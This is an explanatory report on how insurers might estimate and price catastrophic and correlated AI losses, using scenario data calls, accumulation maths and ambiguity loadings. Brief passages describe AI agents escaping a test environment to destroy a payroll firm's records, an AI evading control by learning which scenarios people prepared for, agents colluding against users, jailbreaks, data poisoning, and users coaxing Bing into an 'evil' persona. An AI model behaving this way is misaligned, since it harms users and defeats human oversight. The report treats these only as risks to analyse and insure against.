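| X(t) | Total loss in the period |
| λ (lambda) | Average number of catastrophes per year |
| ξ (xi) | Average loss per catastrophe |
| π (pi) | Share of the imagined risk that an analyst notices without organized speculation, from 0 to 1 |

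The expected annual loss is λ × ξ. (The full model also has a term for gradual losses, which the speculation process deliberately ignores.) For observed events, an analyst estimates λ by dividing the number of catastrophes by the years of observation, and ξ by averaging the losses. An imagined event offers nothing to count, so both numbers have to come from the underwriters. Adding the two products gives what the paper calls the process-knowable risk estimate:

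Estimated annual loss = (λ × ξ for observed events) + (λ × ξ for imagined events)

The paper compares this with the estimate of an analyst who uses history and notices only the share π of the imagined risk. That analyst's estimate is lower by (1 − π) × λ × ξ for each imagined risk.

Suppose that only the $10 million event in the earlier table has happened, and that scenario writers have described the $5 billion event, which has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. The process-knowable estimate is $1 million plus $5 million, or $6 million a year. An analyst who notices only a fifth of the imagined risk estimates $2 million a year. The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year. The standard deviation, which measures how widely losses spread around the average, is about $158 million in the full estimate and $71 million in the analyst's.

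If analysts who rely on history become more alert over time, they partly catch up, so organized speculation is most valuable in its early rounds. The printed formula for this wrongly makes analysts who start out more alert do worse, but the intended result holds once the formula is corrected. The paper also derives a stopping rule, which is to stop once another scenario is no longer worth more than it costs to write and underwrite. More detailed scenarios cost more, and in the model they reduce the random error in the loss estimates without changing the average.

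### What the comparison assumes

Much of this result is true by definition. Carpenter and colleagues measure the analyst's shortfall against their own estimate instead of the true risk, so an analyst who counts only a fifth of that estimate must fall short. They also assume that an analyst who does not speculate cannot estimate the imagined events better than the underwriters can.

If the underwriters overstate λ, speculation can make the estimate worse. Suppose the true yearly probability of the $5 billion event is 1 in 100,000. The true expected annual loss is then $1.05 million, and the analyst's $2 million is much closer than the underwriters' $6 million. The paper allows for errors in the estimated size of losses but assumes they average out to zero. That assumption is hard to defend if all the underwriters have read the same alarming story.

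The model also treats catastrophes as independent, so one event does not make the next more likely. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new vulnerability, and that a failed power grid can bring down other systems. Expected losses still add up correctly when events are related, but the model would understate the chance of a very bad year. The scenarios also must not overlap. If one covers an attack on the New York subway and another covers an attack on any American subway, adding them counts the losses from a New York attack twice.

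### The Treasury's terrorism data call

The US government already runs part of this procedure for terrorism. Every year since 2017, the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office has presented insurers with a hypothetical attack, according to its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The scenario is part of an annual "data call" under the terrorism insurance act, in which insurers also report their premiums and exposure.

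The 2026 scenario in the US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) is set at 11:00 a.m. on June 10, 2025. Terrorists seize a loaded cargo jet leaving Dulles airport and blow it up 70 metres above Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The Treasury specifies the explosion's coordinates and its force, equal to 10 tons of TNT. Insurers must assume 100% property damage within 100 metres, 50% between 100 and 300 metres, and 25% between 300 and 500 metres, an area that includes 11 data centres. They must also assume that 40% of the insured workers in the area die.

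At the same moment, the group uses malware to disable a large cloud provider across the United States. A quarter of the service returns after 18 hours, another quarter after 36 hours, another after three days and the last after seven, which makes the average interruption about three days. Each insurer estimates its total loss and then splits it into six parts:

- the amount its policyholders bear through their deductibles
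- its own net loss within its deductible under the federal programme
- the reinsurance it can collect within that deductible
- its claim on the government
- its own share of the losses above the deductible
- the reinsurance it can collect on that share

The Treasury settles several legal questions in advance by requiring insurers to assume that it quickly certifies the attack as terrorism and that exclusions for critical infrastructure do not apply. It also tells them to leave out legal liability because, as the Federal Insurance Office explains, insurers find it hard to predict who would sue whom after an attack by a third party. Leaving out liability in a scenario for an AI disaster would exclude any claims against the developer.

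The reported losses add up to about $14.6 billion, nearly nine-tenths of it under cyber policies. About a third of the total falls on captives, insurers that companies set up to cover their own risks. The 2025 scenario, an attack in Newark, produced only about $1.5 billion in losses. The $14.6 billion may overstate the loss from any single failure, because the Treasury tells each insurer to choose the cloud provider whose failure would cost it most, and different insurers may have chosen different providers.

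Participation is high because the law requires it. Insurers representing at least 99.7% of the premiums of larger domestic companies responded in 2026. The figure for small insurers was at least 74.1%, but the office does not ask them the scenario question. Insurers report through a data contractor, the Insurance Services Office, whose AI exclusions appear above. The Treasury receives only combined or anonymous results.

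Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) put the government's cost of running the whole terrorism programme at $4 million to $7 million a year, so the data call alone must cost the government less. Insurers also pay for their own staff time. PolicyRisk's *Treasury Seeks Insurer Data on Terrorism Risk Program*, a summary of the 2025 notice, gives an official estimate of 51,070 hours in total for about 1,015 respondents, which adds roughly $5 million at an illustrative $100 an hour.

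### A data call for AI

In August 2026, Carpenter and colleagues proposed that the government run a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risk. They expect it to produce written scenarios, which would help officials plan countermeasures, and loss estimates from professional estimators. Existing AI war games rarely produce systematic loss estimates.

Lloyd's of London, a private market in which many separate syndicates sell insurance, has used "realistic disaster scenarios" for decades to estimate how much its members could lose in one event. Carpenter and colleagues argue that a government exercise would reach more insurers, because only a government can compel them to reply. They report that 57 underwriting firms took part in Lloyd's exercises in 2023, while more than 700 companies responded to the Treasury in 2017.

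The essay also argues that terrorism looked uninsurable in late 2001 and now has a thriving market. This is weak evidence for data calls, because the scenario questions began 15 years after the federal programme. The Federal Insurance Office reports that industry representatives credit the programme as a whole for the availability of cover. The essay also says the Treasury checks its catastrophe estimates against state data, but the check the office describes compares premiums, and no state has a figure for the cost of an attack that never happened.

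Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be much larger than most terrorist attacks and could spread from one system to another. They reply that insurers can reuse what they know about epidemics and cyberattacks not caused by AI, and that nobody will know whether the method works until someone tries it. The first reply is convincing for estimating damage, since treating a patient costs the same whoever designed the pathogen. One earlier Treasury scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced losses above $240 billion, so large losses alone would not make the method unusable.

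*Dark Speculation* includes a scenario in which a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars. The scenario gives the number of passengers exposed, 5,000, but not how many die or how long the subway stays closed, both of which an underwriter would need to know.

A scenario closer to the Treasury's format might run as follows. At 9:00 a.m. on Tuesday, March 9, 2027, AI agents escape from a frontier developer's test environment. They break into a payroll company that serves 40,000 US employers and delete its live records and most of its backups. Half the employers get service back after three days and the rest after ten. The table shows how much of the underwriter's form someone could complete. All the figures are invented.

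| Field | Entry | How far an underwriter can get |
|---|---|---|
| Date, target and method | As described | The scenario writer chooses them |
| Employers affected | 40,000 | Insurers can count their own customers, if they have asked who runs each one's payroll |
| Length of interruption | 6.5 days on average | The writer chooses it, with past ransomware attacks as a guide |
| Lost income | $5,000 per employer per day, or $1.3 billion | Insurers can substitute their customers' real revenue and policy limits |
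| Effect of AI exclusions | Uncertain | Insurers know their own wording, but courts have had little chance to interpret the 2026 forms |
| Claims against the developer | Unknown | The law is unsettled |
| Attacks on other companies | None assumed | No data show how often agents built on the same model would behave alike |
| Yearly probability | Blank | No past cases exist, and each new model changes the odds |

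The first four rows are as complete as the Treasury's cloud scenario. The writer can also fill in the next three with assumptions, as the Treasury does when it tells insurers to ignore exclusions and liability. But assuming that nobody sues the developer would leave out the loss that the developer's insurer most wants to estimate.

### Vivid stories

Adding details to a disaster scenario can make it seem more likely, although each detail makes it less likely. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate the probability of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. On average, people gave a higher probability to a flood caused by a California earthquake than to one anywhere in North America from any cause.

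Carpenter and colleagues answer this worry by keeping the writers and underwriters independent. Underwriters who had no part in writing a scenario are freer to call it nearly impossible. In the paper's mathematics, this works if the underwriters assign lower frequencies to more exaggerated scenarios. If they are as anxious as the writers, one inflated estimate can push the total past the level at which a regulator would ban or delay an AI system. An analyst who never speculated might avoid that mistake. The danger is greatest in the early rounds, when few other estimates dilute the bad one.

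So the reply depends on how underwriters behave, and the paper has no evidence about that. The 2026 essay says the existing data calls give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. They can't, because the Treasury tells insurers to assume the attack happens and asks only what it would cost. An AI version would also have to collect probabilities, preferably from underwriters who have not seen one another's answers. The essay welcomes a tool that Moody's is developing to divide losses among the Treasury's categories. But if insurers also relied on one vendor's software for the estimates themselves, hundreds of replies might reflect only that vendor's view, even if the underwriters had not seen one another's answers.

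### Events missing from the list

No list of scenarios will ever be complete. Carpenter and colleagues reply that unimagined events don't affect the comparison between analysts who speculate and analysts who don't, because both miss them. That is correct, but an insurer with broadly worded policies still has to pay for those events. They also concede that a long list can make people overconfident, so that they underestimate what it leaves out.

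Scenario writers tend to think of events that resemble past ones or fall within their own field. The paper suggests using varied teams and auditing how they work. It also raises the possibility that an AI system trying to evade human control could learn which scenarios people have prepared for and do something else. Keeping some scenarios secret would help, but would conflict with the plan to publish each one for others to use.

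Analysts can use near misses to estimate roughly how incomplete a list of scenarios is. Under a rule devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about equal to the share of past observations that are the only one of their kind. If analysts sorted 80 loss-of-control incidents and found 12 that resembled no other, the chance that the next would be new would be about 15%. The rule assumes that the mix of incidents stays the same, but a new generation of models could quickly change it. A low figure would also be weak evidence that a list of catastrophes is nearly complete, because the worst events may not resemble any near miss.

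### Losses without frequencies

The most serious limit of a data call is that an estimate of the loss does not show how often the loss will happen. The Treasury's form has no box for the yearly probability. If that probability were 1 in 100 for the Ashburn attack, its $14.6 billion cost would add $146 million to the expected annual loss. At 1 in 10,000, it would add less than $1.5 million.

To estimate frequencies, the Federal Insurance Office uses a separate commercial model of cyber risk. In one exercise, it ran 10,000 simulations of a ransomware attack on an email provider, using a portfolio based on 23 small insurers. The simulated losses averaged $20.5 million a year, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding about $1.7 billion in a year. A vendor can check such a model against the long history of ransomware claims, but there is no such history for attacks by escaped AI agents.

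*Dark Speculation* avoids this gap in principle, because its underwriters must estimate probability as well as loss. It does not explain how they would estimate the probability, though they might break the scenario into steps and estimate each one. They would also have to decide which events the probability covers. An earlier Treasury scenario described a radioactive car bomb exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 a.m. on September 19, 2023. The chance of exactly that event was practically zero, so a useful frequency would have to cover a wider class, such as radioactive bombs in any large American city. Underwriters who chose different classes could give very different numbers even if they agreed about the danger.

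An insurer can still use a loss estimate without knowing how likely the loss is. Suppose it learns from an AI data call that the failure of one AI provider would cost it $800 million, and it has $500 million of capital. It can then lower its policy limits or buy reinsurance.

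## Measuring losses that strike many policyholders at once

An insurer could know the exact chance and cost of a claim on every policy it sells and still not know whether it can pay next year's claims. The total loss depends on how many customers the same failure affects, so estimating a single scenario is not enough either.

### One thousand policies

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. The expected loss is $10 million a year whether or not the claims are related. If the claims are independent, the insurer will usually receive around ten a year. The standard deviation of its annual loss is about $3.1 million, and the chance of losing more than $20 million in a year is about 0.15%. But if every claim has the same cause, such as the failure of an AI model that all 1,000 customers use, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying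 nothing and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion.

European Union rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years. This means being able to pay $19 million in claims on the independent policies, but the full $1 billion on the policies with a shared cause.

Most real portfolios fall between these extremes. If any two policies have the same correlation ρ (rho), which runs from 0 for independent claims to 1 for claims that always occur together, the standard deviation is:

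$1 million × √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Here n is the number of policies and p is the yearly chance of a claim on each.

| Correlation between any two policies | Expected loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $3.1 million |
| 0.01 | $10 million | $10.4 million |
| 0.1 | $10 million | $31.6 million |
| 1 | $10 million | $99.5 million |

The 0.1 row roughly describes a case where a tenth of each policy's risk comes from a shared failure with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, and the rest comes from unrelated accidents. Like the earlier $5 billion event, which had the same probability, the shared failure would probably not occur in 30 years. Until it did, the insurer would see about $9 million of claims a year, scattered as independent claims should be, and could reasonably conclude that its policies' risks were unrelated.

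Insurers normally reduce the variation in their total losses by selling more policies. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026), which applies insurance mathematics to software subscriptions, gives the standard result that the spread of independent losses, relative to the expected loss, falls with the square root of the number of policies. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 independent policies cuts the standard deviation from 31% of the expected loss to 3%. If all the claims share a cause, the standard deviation stays at about ten times the expected loss, and losses in the worst year grow from $1 billion to $100 billion.

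### Where shared causes come from

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al., July 2026) lists six sources of accumulation risk for AI. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI liability insurance. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider the paper's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. But Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, also concludes that failures affecting many organizations at once are much harder to insure than ordinary AI errors, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*.

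Several of the six sources involve a supplier that many businesses share. Trout and colleagues estimate that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing on which AI agents run, so a regional outage at any of them could stop many agents. Developers of popular applications can also spread faults. One vulnerability affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce and could have leaked customer data. Security researchers, rather than criminals, have found most of the documented vulnerabilities.

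A foundation model can cause problems without going offline. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found it so sycophantic that it reinforced delusions. Withdrawing a model can also change many businesses' risks at once, because they all have to move to a replacement.

Customers of different suppliers can still suffer losses at the same time if the suppliers' technology shares a weakness. Examples include a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) that works on every major model, poisoned data that enters several companies' training sets, and malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. Trout and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated such attacks but that none has caused a major loss. They add that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so harm from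 a hidden weakness has less time to build up than harm from a toxic chemical.

A new AI model can raise losses for businesses that do not use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. If attackers obtained a model like that, claims would become more likely on nearly every cyber policy, and an insurer could not protect itself by refusing to cover Anthropic's customers.

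Interactions between agents are harder to predict. Agents can fail to coordinate, pursue conflicting goals or collude against their users, and feedback between them can make a small fault grow, much as automated trading has caused sudden market crashes. In an early example of feedback from 2023, users persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an "evil" character and posted the results online. Bing then found the posts and used them as context, which made the character easier to bring out again. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than 50 people in the world study such failures full-time, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that more people should.

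The last source is a change in the law. If an appeal court decided that companies are liable for their agents' mistakes in circumstances where most lawyers had assumed they were not, thousands of unrelated disputes would become more expensive on the same day. Trout and colleagues partly blame unexpected legal changes for the near-collapse of the US liability insurance market in the 1980s. A ruling can also affect claims under policies from earlier years, which the insurer priced under the old law, whereas an outage affects only the policies that cover that date.

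RAND identifies five mechanisms in its September 2026 report through which AI could produce accumulation losses across different lines of insurance. The spread across lines matters because insurers often manage each line separately. One faulty model might lead to a professional negligence claim against one customer and a shareholder lawsuit against another, and the two underwriters might never share what they know. RAND's count is not independent support for Trout's list, because Sasha Romanosky, whom RAND's *Insurance Research* lists as one of the report's two authors, also co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

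### How concentrated the providers are

Trout and colleagues say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold about 80% of the foundation model market, and elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of deployments. But they also say that nobody systematically tracks the percentage of AI agents that depend on these three providers. The 80% is therefore best treated as a rough market share. An insurer that specializes in hospitals or law firms could have a very different mix of customers.

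If three companies with equal shares hold 80% of a market, the failure of one would affect about 27% of customers, not 80%. Suppose the 1,000 policyholders in the example were divided equally among three providers, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of failing. The expected loss would still be $10 million. Some provider would fail in about 3% of years, but a single failure would cost about $333 million instead of $1 billion, and the standard deviation would fall from $99.5 million to about $57 million. The chance of all three failing in the same year would be one in a million.

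That last figure holds only if losses are independent across policyholders, which nobody has established. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* summarizes a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that current model evaluations do not measure whether failures could be correlated across policyholders. Gallagher Re also argues that developers who all optimize for the same narrow tests may end up with models that behave alike.

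Trout and colleagues give two reasons why one provider's failure might do less damage than its market share suggests. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. The second reason would be very important if true, but they cite no evidence for it. They also say that developers choose whether to set up these backups, and that model providers are not yet as reliable as the large cloud companies.

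A backup may also fail when everyone needs it at once. If a provider with 40% of the traffic went down and all its customers switched, the remaining providers would have to handle two-thirds more traffic than usual. Trout and colleagues want standard protocols that would spread this demand and prevent one failure from causing others. Leung and colleagues observe that a second supplier helps only if it actually has the capacity, which a customer can check by switching to it as a test.

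Backups work best against outages because outages are obvious. If a model keeps running but gives subtly wrong answers, a business will not switch to its backup until somebody notices. Two model providers may also run on the same cloud, so one outage could disable both. A business also cannot protect itself from a court ruling by choosing different suppliers.

Leung and colleagues think provider concentration is the main new obstacle to insuring AI. They say it would count against this view if a serious provider failure caused widespread losses among insurers' customers but little disruption in the insurance market, because the problem would then be smaller than it now appears.

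### Heavy tails

Every claim so far has cost exactly $1 million. Catastrophic losses vary enormously in size, and a few of the largest can account for most of the total. Gomes notes that catastrophe modellers commonly use a generalized Pareto distribution for losses above some threshold. The simplest version, the ordinary Pareto distribution, has a minimum loss m and an exponent α (alpha):

Probability that a loss exceeds x = (m ÷ x)^α, for any x of at least m

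A smaller exponent α gives a heavier tail, so very large losses are more common. The average loss is m × α ÷ (α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite if α is 1 or below.

| Exponent | Chance that a loss exceeds 10 times the minimum | Average loss | Average payment with a limit of 10 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 3 times the minimum | 2.4 times the minimum |
| 1.1 | 7.9% | 11 times the minimum | 3.1 times the minimum |
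| 1.0 | 10% | Infinite | 3.3 times the minimum |
| 0.9 | 12.6% | Infinite | 3.6 times the minimum |

An infinite average means that the average of past losses never settles down, because sooner or later a new loss is large enough to pull it up again. No disaster can destroy more than everything people own, so a modeller can set a ceiling on losses to make the average finite, but the answer then depends on the ceiling. At an exponent of 1, the average is about 8 times the minimum loss if losses are capped at 1,000 times the minimum, and about 15 times if they are capped at a million times.

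It would be hard to tell from data which exponent is right. The standard error of the usual estimate is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of losses. With 100 recorded catastrophes and an estimate of 1.1, the standard error would be 0.11, so the true exponent could easily be 1. No such record exists for AI, and nobody has evidence that the costs of AI catastrophes would follow a Pareto distribution.

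A policy limit makes most of this disagreement irrelevant to the insurer. Suppose the minimum loss is $10 million and the policy pays no more than $100 million. An underwriter who thought the exponent was 1.5 would expect to pay an average of $24 million per event, and one who thought it was 0.9 would expect to pay $36 million. A higher premium could cover that gap. Without the limit, the first would expect an average of $30 million and the second could not calculate an average. The policyholder or the victims still bear any losses above the limit.

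A limit on each policy also does not stop many policyholders from claiming at once. Gomes points out that an insurer's total loss cannot exceed the sum of its limits, but that sum can be very large. Munich Re offers cover for AI model errors with limits of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. An insurer that sold 1,000 policies of that size could owe $50 billion. Aon's Kalinich thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Ten full claims of $50 million would add up to the higher figure.

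For now, insurers control accumulation by setting low limits and excluding failures of upstream models. Trout and colleagues call these tools "blunt (but effective)" and rightly argue that a market relying on them will provide little cover for catastrophes.

### What cyber catastrophe models can do

Insurers faced a similar problem when their customers moved to the cloud, and modelling firms responded with catastrophe models for cyber risk. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, describes the four components by which one of these firms, CyberCube, sorts the events in its catalogue: the attacker, the attacker's methods, the technology that many victims share, and the resulting losses. The shared technology is the "single point of failure", and its role is much like that of a hurricane's path. A modeller who knows which policyholders depend on a particular cloud provider can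 simulate an outage there and estimate how much income each one would lose per hour.

Recent outages give some idea of how well modelers can estimate such losses. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Within a week, CyberCube estimated that insurers would lose between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Parametrix, which monitors cloud services, estimated between $540 million and $1.08 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone. The two ranges overlap but cover different groups of companies. After an Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025, CyberCube's range was much wider in relative terms, from $38 million to $581 million.

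The modellers made those estimates after the event, when they knew what had failed and roughly how long the failure had lasted. Their highest figure for the Amazon outage was still 15 times the lowest, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to predict such losses. The comparisons also do not test the estimated probability of an outage, and neither event was large enough to show whether the models can estimate a loss of tens of billions of dollars. Even hurricane modellers, who have much better data, disagree about how large the losses from a repeat of Hurricane Andrew would be.

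An AI outage fits this kind of risk model fairly well, because hours offline provide a rough measure of severity. An AI model that gives bad answers is much harder to include, because no one has a comparable measure for something like bad legal advice. Leung and colleagues contrast such a fault with a hurricane, whose damage rises with its measured strength. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, adds that losses from such a fault could spread quickly across industries and countries, so an insurer could not rely on geography to separate its risks.

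Laux and colleagues propose six families of AI events. Two of them, supply chain failures and attacks that use AI, mostly resemble existing cyber events. The other four, copyright disputes, wrong outputs, bad automated decisions and physical accidents, mostly do not, because they can occur without a hacker or an outage and lead to claims under many kinds of policy. CyberCube sells risk models and benefits if insurers decide they need new ones, but it has also been fairly open about what its present tools leave out. In April 2026 Artemis quoted the company as saying that insurers treat AI as a "force multiplier" within existing loss models. CyberCube expected that insurers would need to model dependencies on computing, cloud services and AI models explicitly if AI becomes core infrastructure.

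### The missing data

A cyber modeller can learn a good deal by scanning a company's systems from outside. Laux and colleagues explain that such a scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude but cannot easily show what for. If one company uses the model to polish emails and another lets it approve payments, the same fault would cost the first almost nothing but could cost the second an enormous amount. Insurers can ask customers how they use AI, but the answers soon become outdated, and many companies do not fully know how their own staff use it.

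Claims records are also poor at revealing shared causes. The insurer Allianz Commercial warns that companies may record AI losses under cyber, product liability, crime or directors' liability (IT-Online, *Reported AI losses understate true risk*, 2026). If one bad model update caused claims in all four categories, an insurer might count four unrelated losses. It would be especially easy to miss what Allianz calls "AI-dependency" losses, in which something other than AI causes the initial problem but a business suffers more because it cannot work without its AI systems.

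The table sets out what a modeller would need in order to simulate an AI accumulation event.

| Data | Who holds it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and cloud each policyholder uses, including through its suppliers | Policyholders, software suppliers, model and cloud providers | A business may not know which model its suppliers use |
| What the model does and what it may do without approval | Policyholders | Uses change faster than annual questionnaires |
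| Whether a backup works under heavy demand | Application developers and providers | A test by one customer does not show what happens if everyone switches |
| Past outages, defects and near misses | Model providers | Public status pages show outages better than wrong answers |
| How many agents interact, and through which services | Providers each see a part | Nobody systematically maps the whole network |
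| Policy limits and wording across all lines | Insurers and reinsurers | Companies keep separate records for each line |
| Which model and version contributed to each claim | Policyholders, providers and claims investigators | Logs may be missing, and claims forms may not ask |
| How often different models fail together | Developers and independent testers could measure it | Current evaluations do not measure this across policyholders |

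Insurers could collect some of this information fairly cheaply. If an insurer asked 1,000 customers to name their main model provider, and 450 customers with $10 million limits each named the same one, a failure at that provider could cost the insurer at most $4.5 billion. The real loss would probably be far smaller, because few customers would claim their full limit, but the insurer would know where its largest concentration was.

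Model providers could contribute more data, since they see how customers use their systems. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers partner with them to track policyholders' use of AI. Policyholders would have to consent, and providers might hesitate to supply figures showing how much damage their own failures could do.

Testers could measure whether models fail together without any customer data. They could give the same tasks to two providers' models and count the tasks on which both fail. If each model fails on 5% of tasks and the failures are independent, both would fail on only 0.25% of tasks. If both failed on 2% instead, a backup model would fail in 40% of the cases where the main model failed, and an insurer that assumed independence would have underestimated the joint failure rate by a factor of eight.

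## Pricing and limiting cover when estimates disagree

An insurer that knew how often AI models fail together would still have to set a price. Suppose a frontier developer asks for $1 billion of cover that pays either in full or not at all in a given year. One expert puts the yearly probability of a full loss at 1 in 1,000, and another at 1 in 50.

### Building the premium

The premium combines the expected loss, the cost of capital, the insurer's expenses and usually an ambiguity loading, which is an extra charge for uncertainty about the probability of a loss. For a $1 billion payout, the expected loss is $1 million a year if the annual probability is 1 in 1,000 and $20 million if it is 1 in 50.

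Capital costs much more. The loss could occur in the first week, so suppose the insurer keeps the full $1 billion available and its investors want 10% a year on top of what the money earns in safe assets. That adds $100 million a year whichever expert is right. The true figure is a little lower because the premium would pay part of a claim. If expenses take up 10% of the premium, the insurer has to charge about $112 million at 1 in 1,000 and $133 million at 1 in 50. The premiums differ by less than a fifth even though the experts' estimates differ by a factor of 20.

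An insurer that gave both experts equal weight would expect to lose $10.5 million a year. If it priced for a probability of 1 in 50 to be safe, it would charge an extra $9.5 million, which is its ambiguity loading. If a perfect model settled the probability at 1 in 1,000, the loading would disappear and the premium would fall from $133 million to $112 million, but the developer would still pay $112 for every dollar of expected loss.

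Holding $1 billion for a single policy is the most expensive way to sell this cover, because an insurer with many unrelated risks can use the same capital for all of them. Suppose an insurer sells ten such policies, covering independent events, and holds enough capital to meet the EU's 1-in-200-year rule. If each event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, two full losses in one year are so unlikely that $1 billion is enough for all ten policies. If the probability is 1 in 50, the insurer needs $2 billion.

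| How the insurer sells the policy | Yearly probability | Expected loss | Cost of capital | Premium, with expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with capital held in full | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $100 million | $112 million |
| Alone, with capital held in full | 1 in 50 | $20 million | $100 million | $133 million |
| As one of ten independent policies | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $10 million | $12 million |
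| As one of ten independent policies | 1 in 50 | $20 million | $20 million | $44 million |

Settling the probability now cuts the premium from $44 million to $12 million, but this saving depends on the losses being independent. If a single event could trigger all ten policies, the insurer would need $10 billion to pay everyone, and the cost of capital would return to $100 million per policy. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, evidence that AI losses are independent would therefore lower the price by about $100 million, five times as much as settling the probability would for a policy sold alone. Better research could also find that the losses are closely related, in which case the high price would be correct.

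A low estimate can also be dangerous if the insurer uses it to decide how much capital to hold. Suppose a test requires enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst 1 in 200 years. If the insurer's only risk is an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, that test alone would require no capital. The insurer could then sell the $1 billion policy cheaply and be unable to pay a claim.

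### How much underwriters charge for not knowing

The insurance scholar Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues spent years measuring ambiguity loadings. For *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (1993), he, Robin Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros sent questionnaires to 896 underwriters at 190 American insurers and received 171 replies. The underwriters priced four versions of hypothetical risks, such as earthquake damage to a factory. Experts either agreed or disagreed about the probability, and the size of the loss was either known or uncertain.

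For the earthquake, average premiums were roughly 20% to 40% higher than for the fully specified risk when only the probability was in dispute, and roughly 40% to 80% higher when the size of the loss was also uncertain.

Hogarth and Kunreuther had found much larger effects in a survey of more than 400 actuaries, who priced insurance against a defective product. When the probability of a loss was about 1 in 1,000, the median premium was around five times higher if the actuaries were unsure of that figure, and around ten times higher if the losses would also all occur together. In their experiments, they also found that aversion to ambiguity weakened as losses became more likely, which suggests that rare catastrophes attract some of the largest loadings.

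Insurers seem to respond differently to different kinds of expert uncertainty. In 2011, Laure Cabantous, Denis Hilton, Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan compared cases where experts agreed on a range of probabilities with cases where each expert gave a different precise figure. American insurance professionals charged more in both cases than for a known probability. When the experts disagreed, they tended to charge more for floods and hurricanes than when the experts agreed on a range, but they charged less for house fires. The two experts in the $1 billion example disagree in the same way, since each gives a precise figure.

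None of these respondents was risking money, and only 19% of the underwriters sent the 1993 survey replied. Most importantly, the questions gave a central estimate, such as 1 in 100, and then made it less certain. An underwriter asked about a catastrophe caused by escaped AI agents would have no agreed figure to start from, so the surveys may understate the loading for that risk.

The surveys also measured whole premiums, which makes it hard to apply them to the $1 billion policy. If ambiguity increased only the expected loss, even a tenfold rise would add $9 million to the premium when the probability of a loss is 1 in 1,000. If ambiguity raised the whole premium by half, it would add $56 million. The second case is plausible because an insurer that distrusts its estimates may want more capital as well as a higher margin.

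In a competitive market, buyers choose the cheapest quote, which may come from the underwriter who has most underestimated the risk. A cautious insurer can protect itself by lowering its coverage limit, say from $1 billion to $50 million.

### Silent cover and exclusions in late 2026

Hindustan Times reports an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90% of the AI risks that insurance covers fall under silent cover, meaning the policies cover them unintentionally. PYMNTS attributes the same figure to the report by AIUC, which sells AI insurance and benefits if insurers see silent cover as a problem. Neither article explains how the figure was estimated.

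Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) gives examples of how older policies might cover AI losses. A general or product liability policy could pay for a crash involving an autonomous vehicle, and an employment policy could pay for discrimination by a hiring tool. A failed logistics platform might lead to a business interruption claim under cyber or property cover. Insurers may have charged nothing for these risks. Carrier Management (2026) reports that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks, a finding CSIS attributes to the reinsurance broker Lockton Re.

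Insurers have responded by preparing exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in filings across 49 states by mid-2026. The number of insurers is much smaller, because a group that files the same form through several subsidiaries in every state can account for hundreds of these filings. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, and cites The Information's report that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests.

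It is much less clear how many customers have lost cover. An insurer has to file a form before using it, but can then leave it out of its policies. Hindustan Times reports that AIG adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, and CSIS notes that AIG has no current plans to use the exclusion. Bloomberg Law calls the rollout limited so far and says policyholders should worry more about older exclusions for data, technology or professional services.

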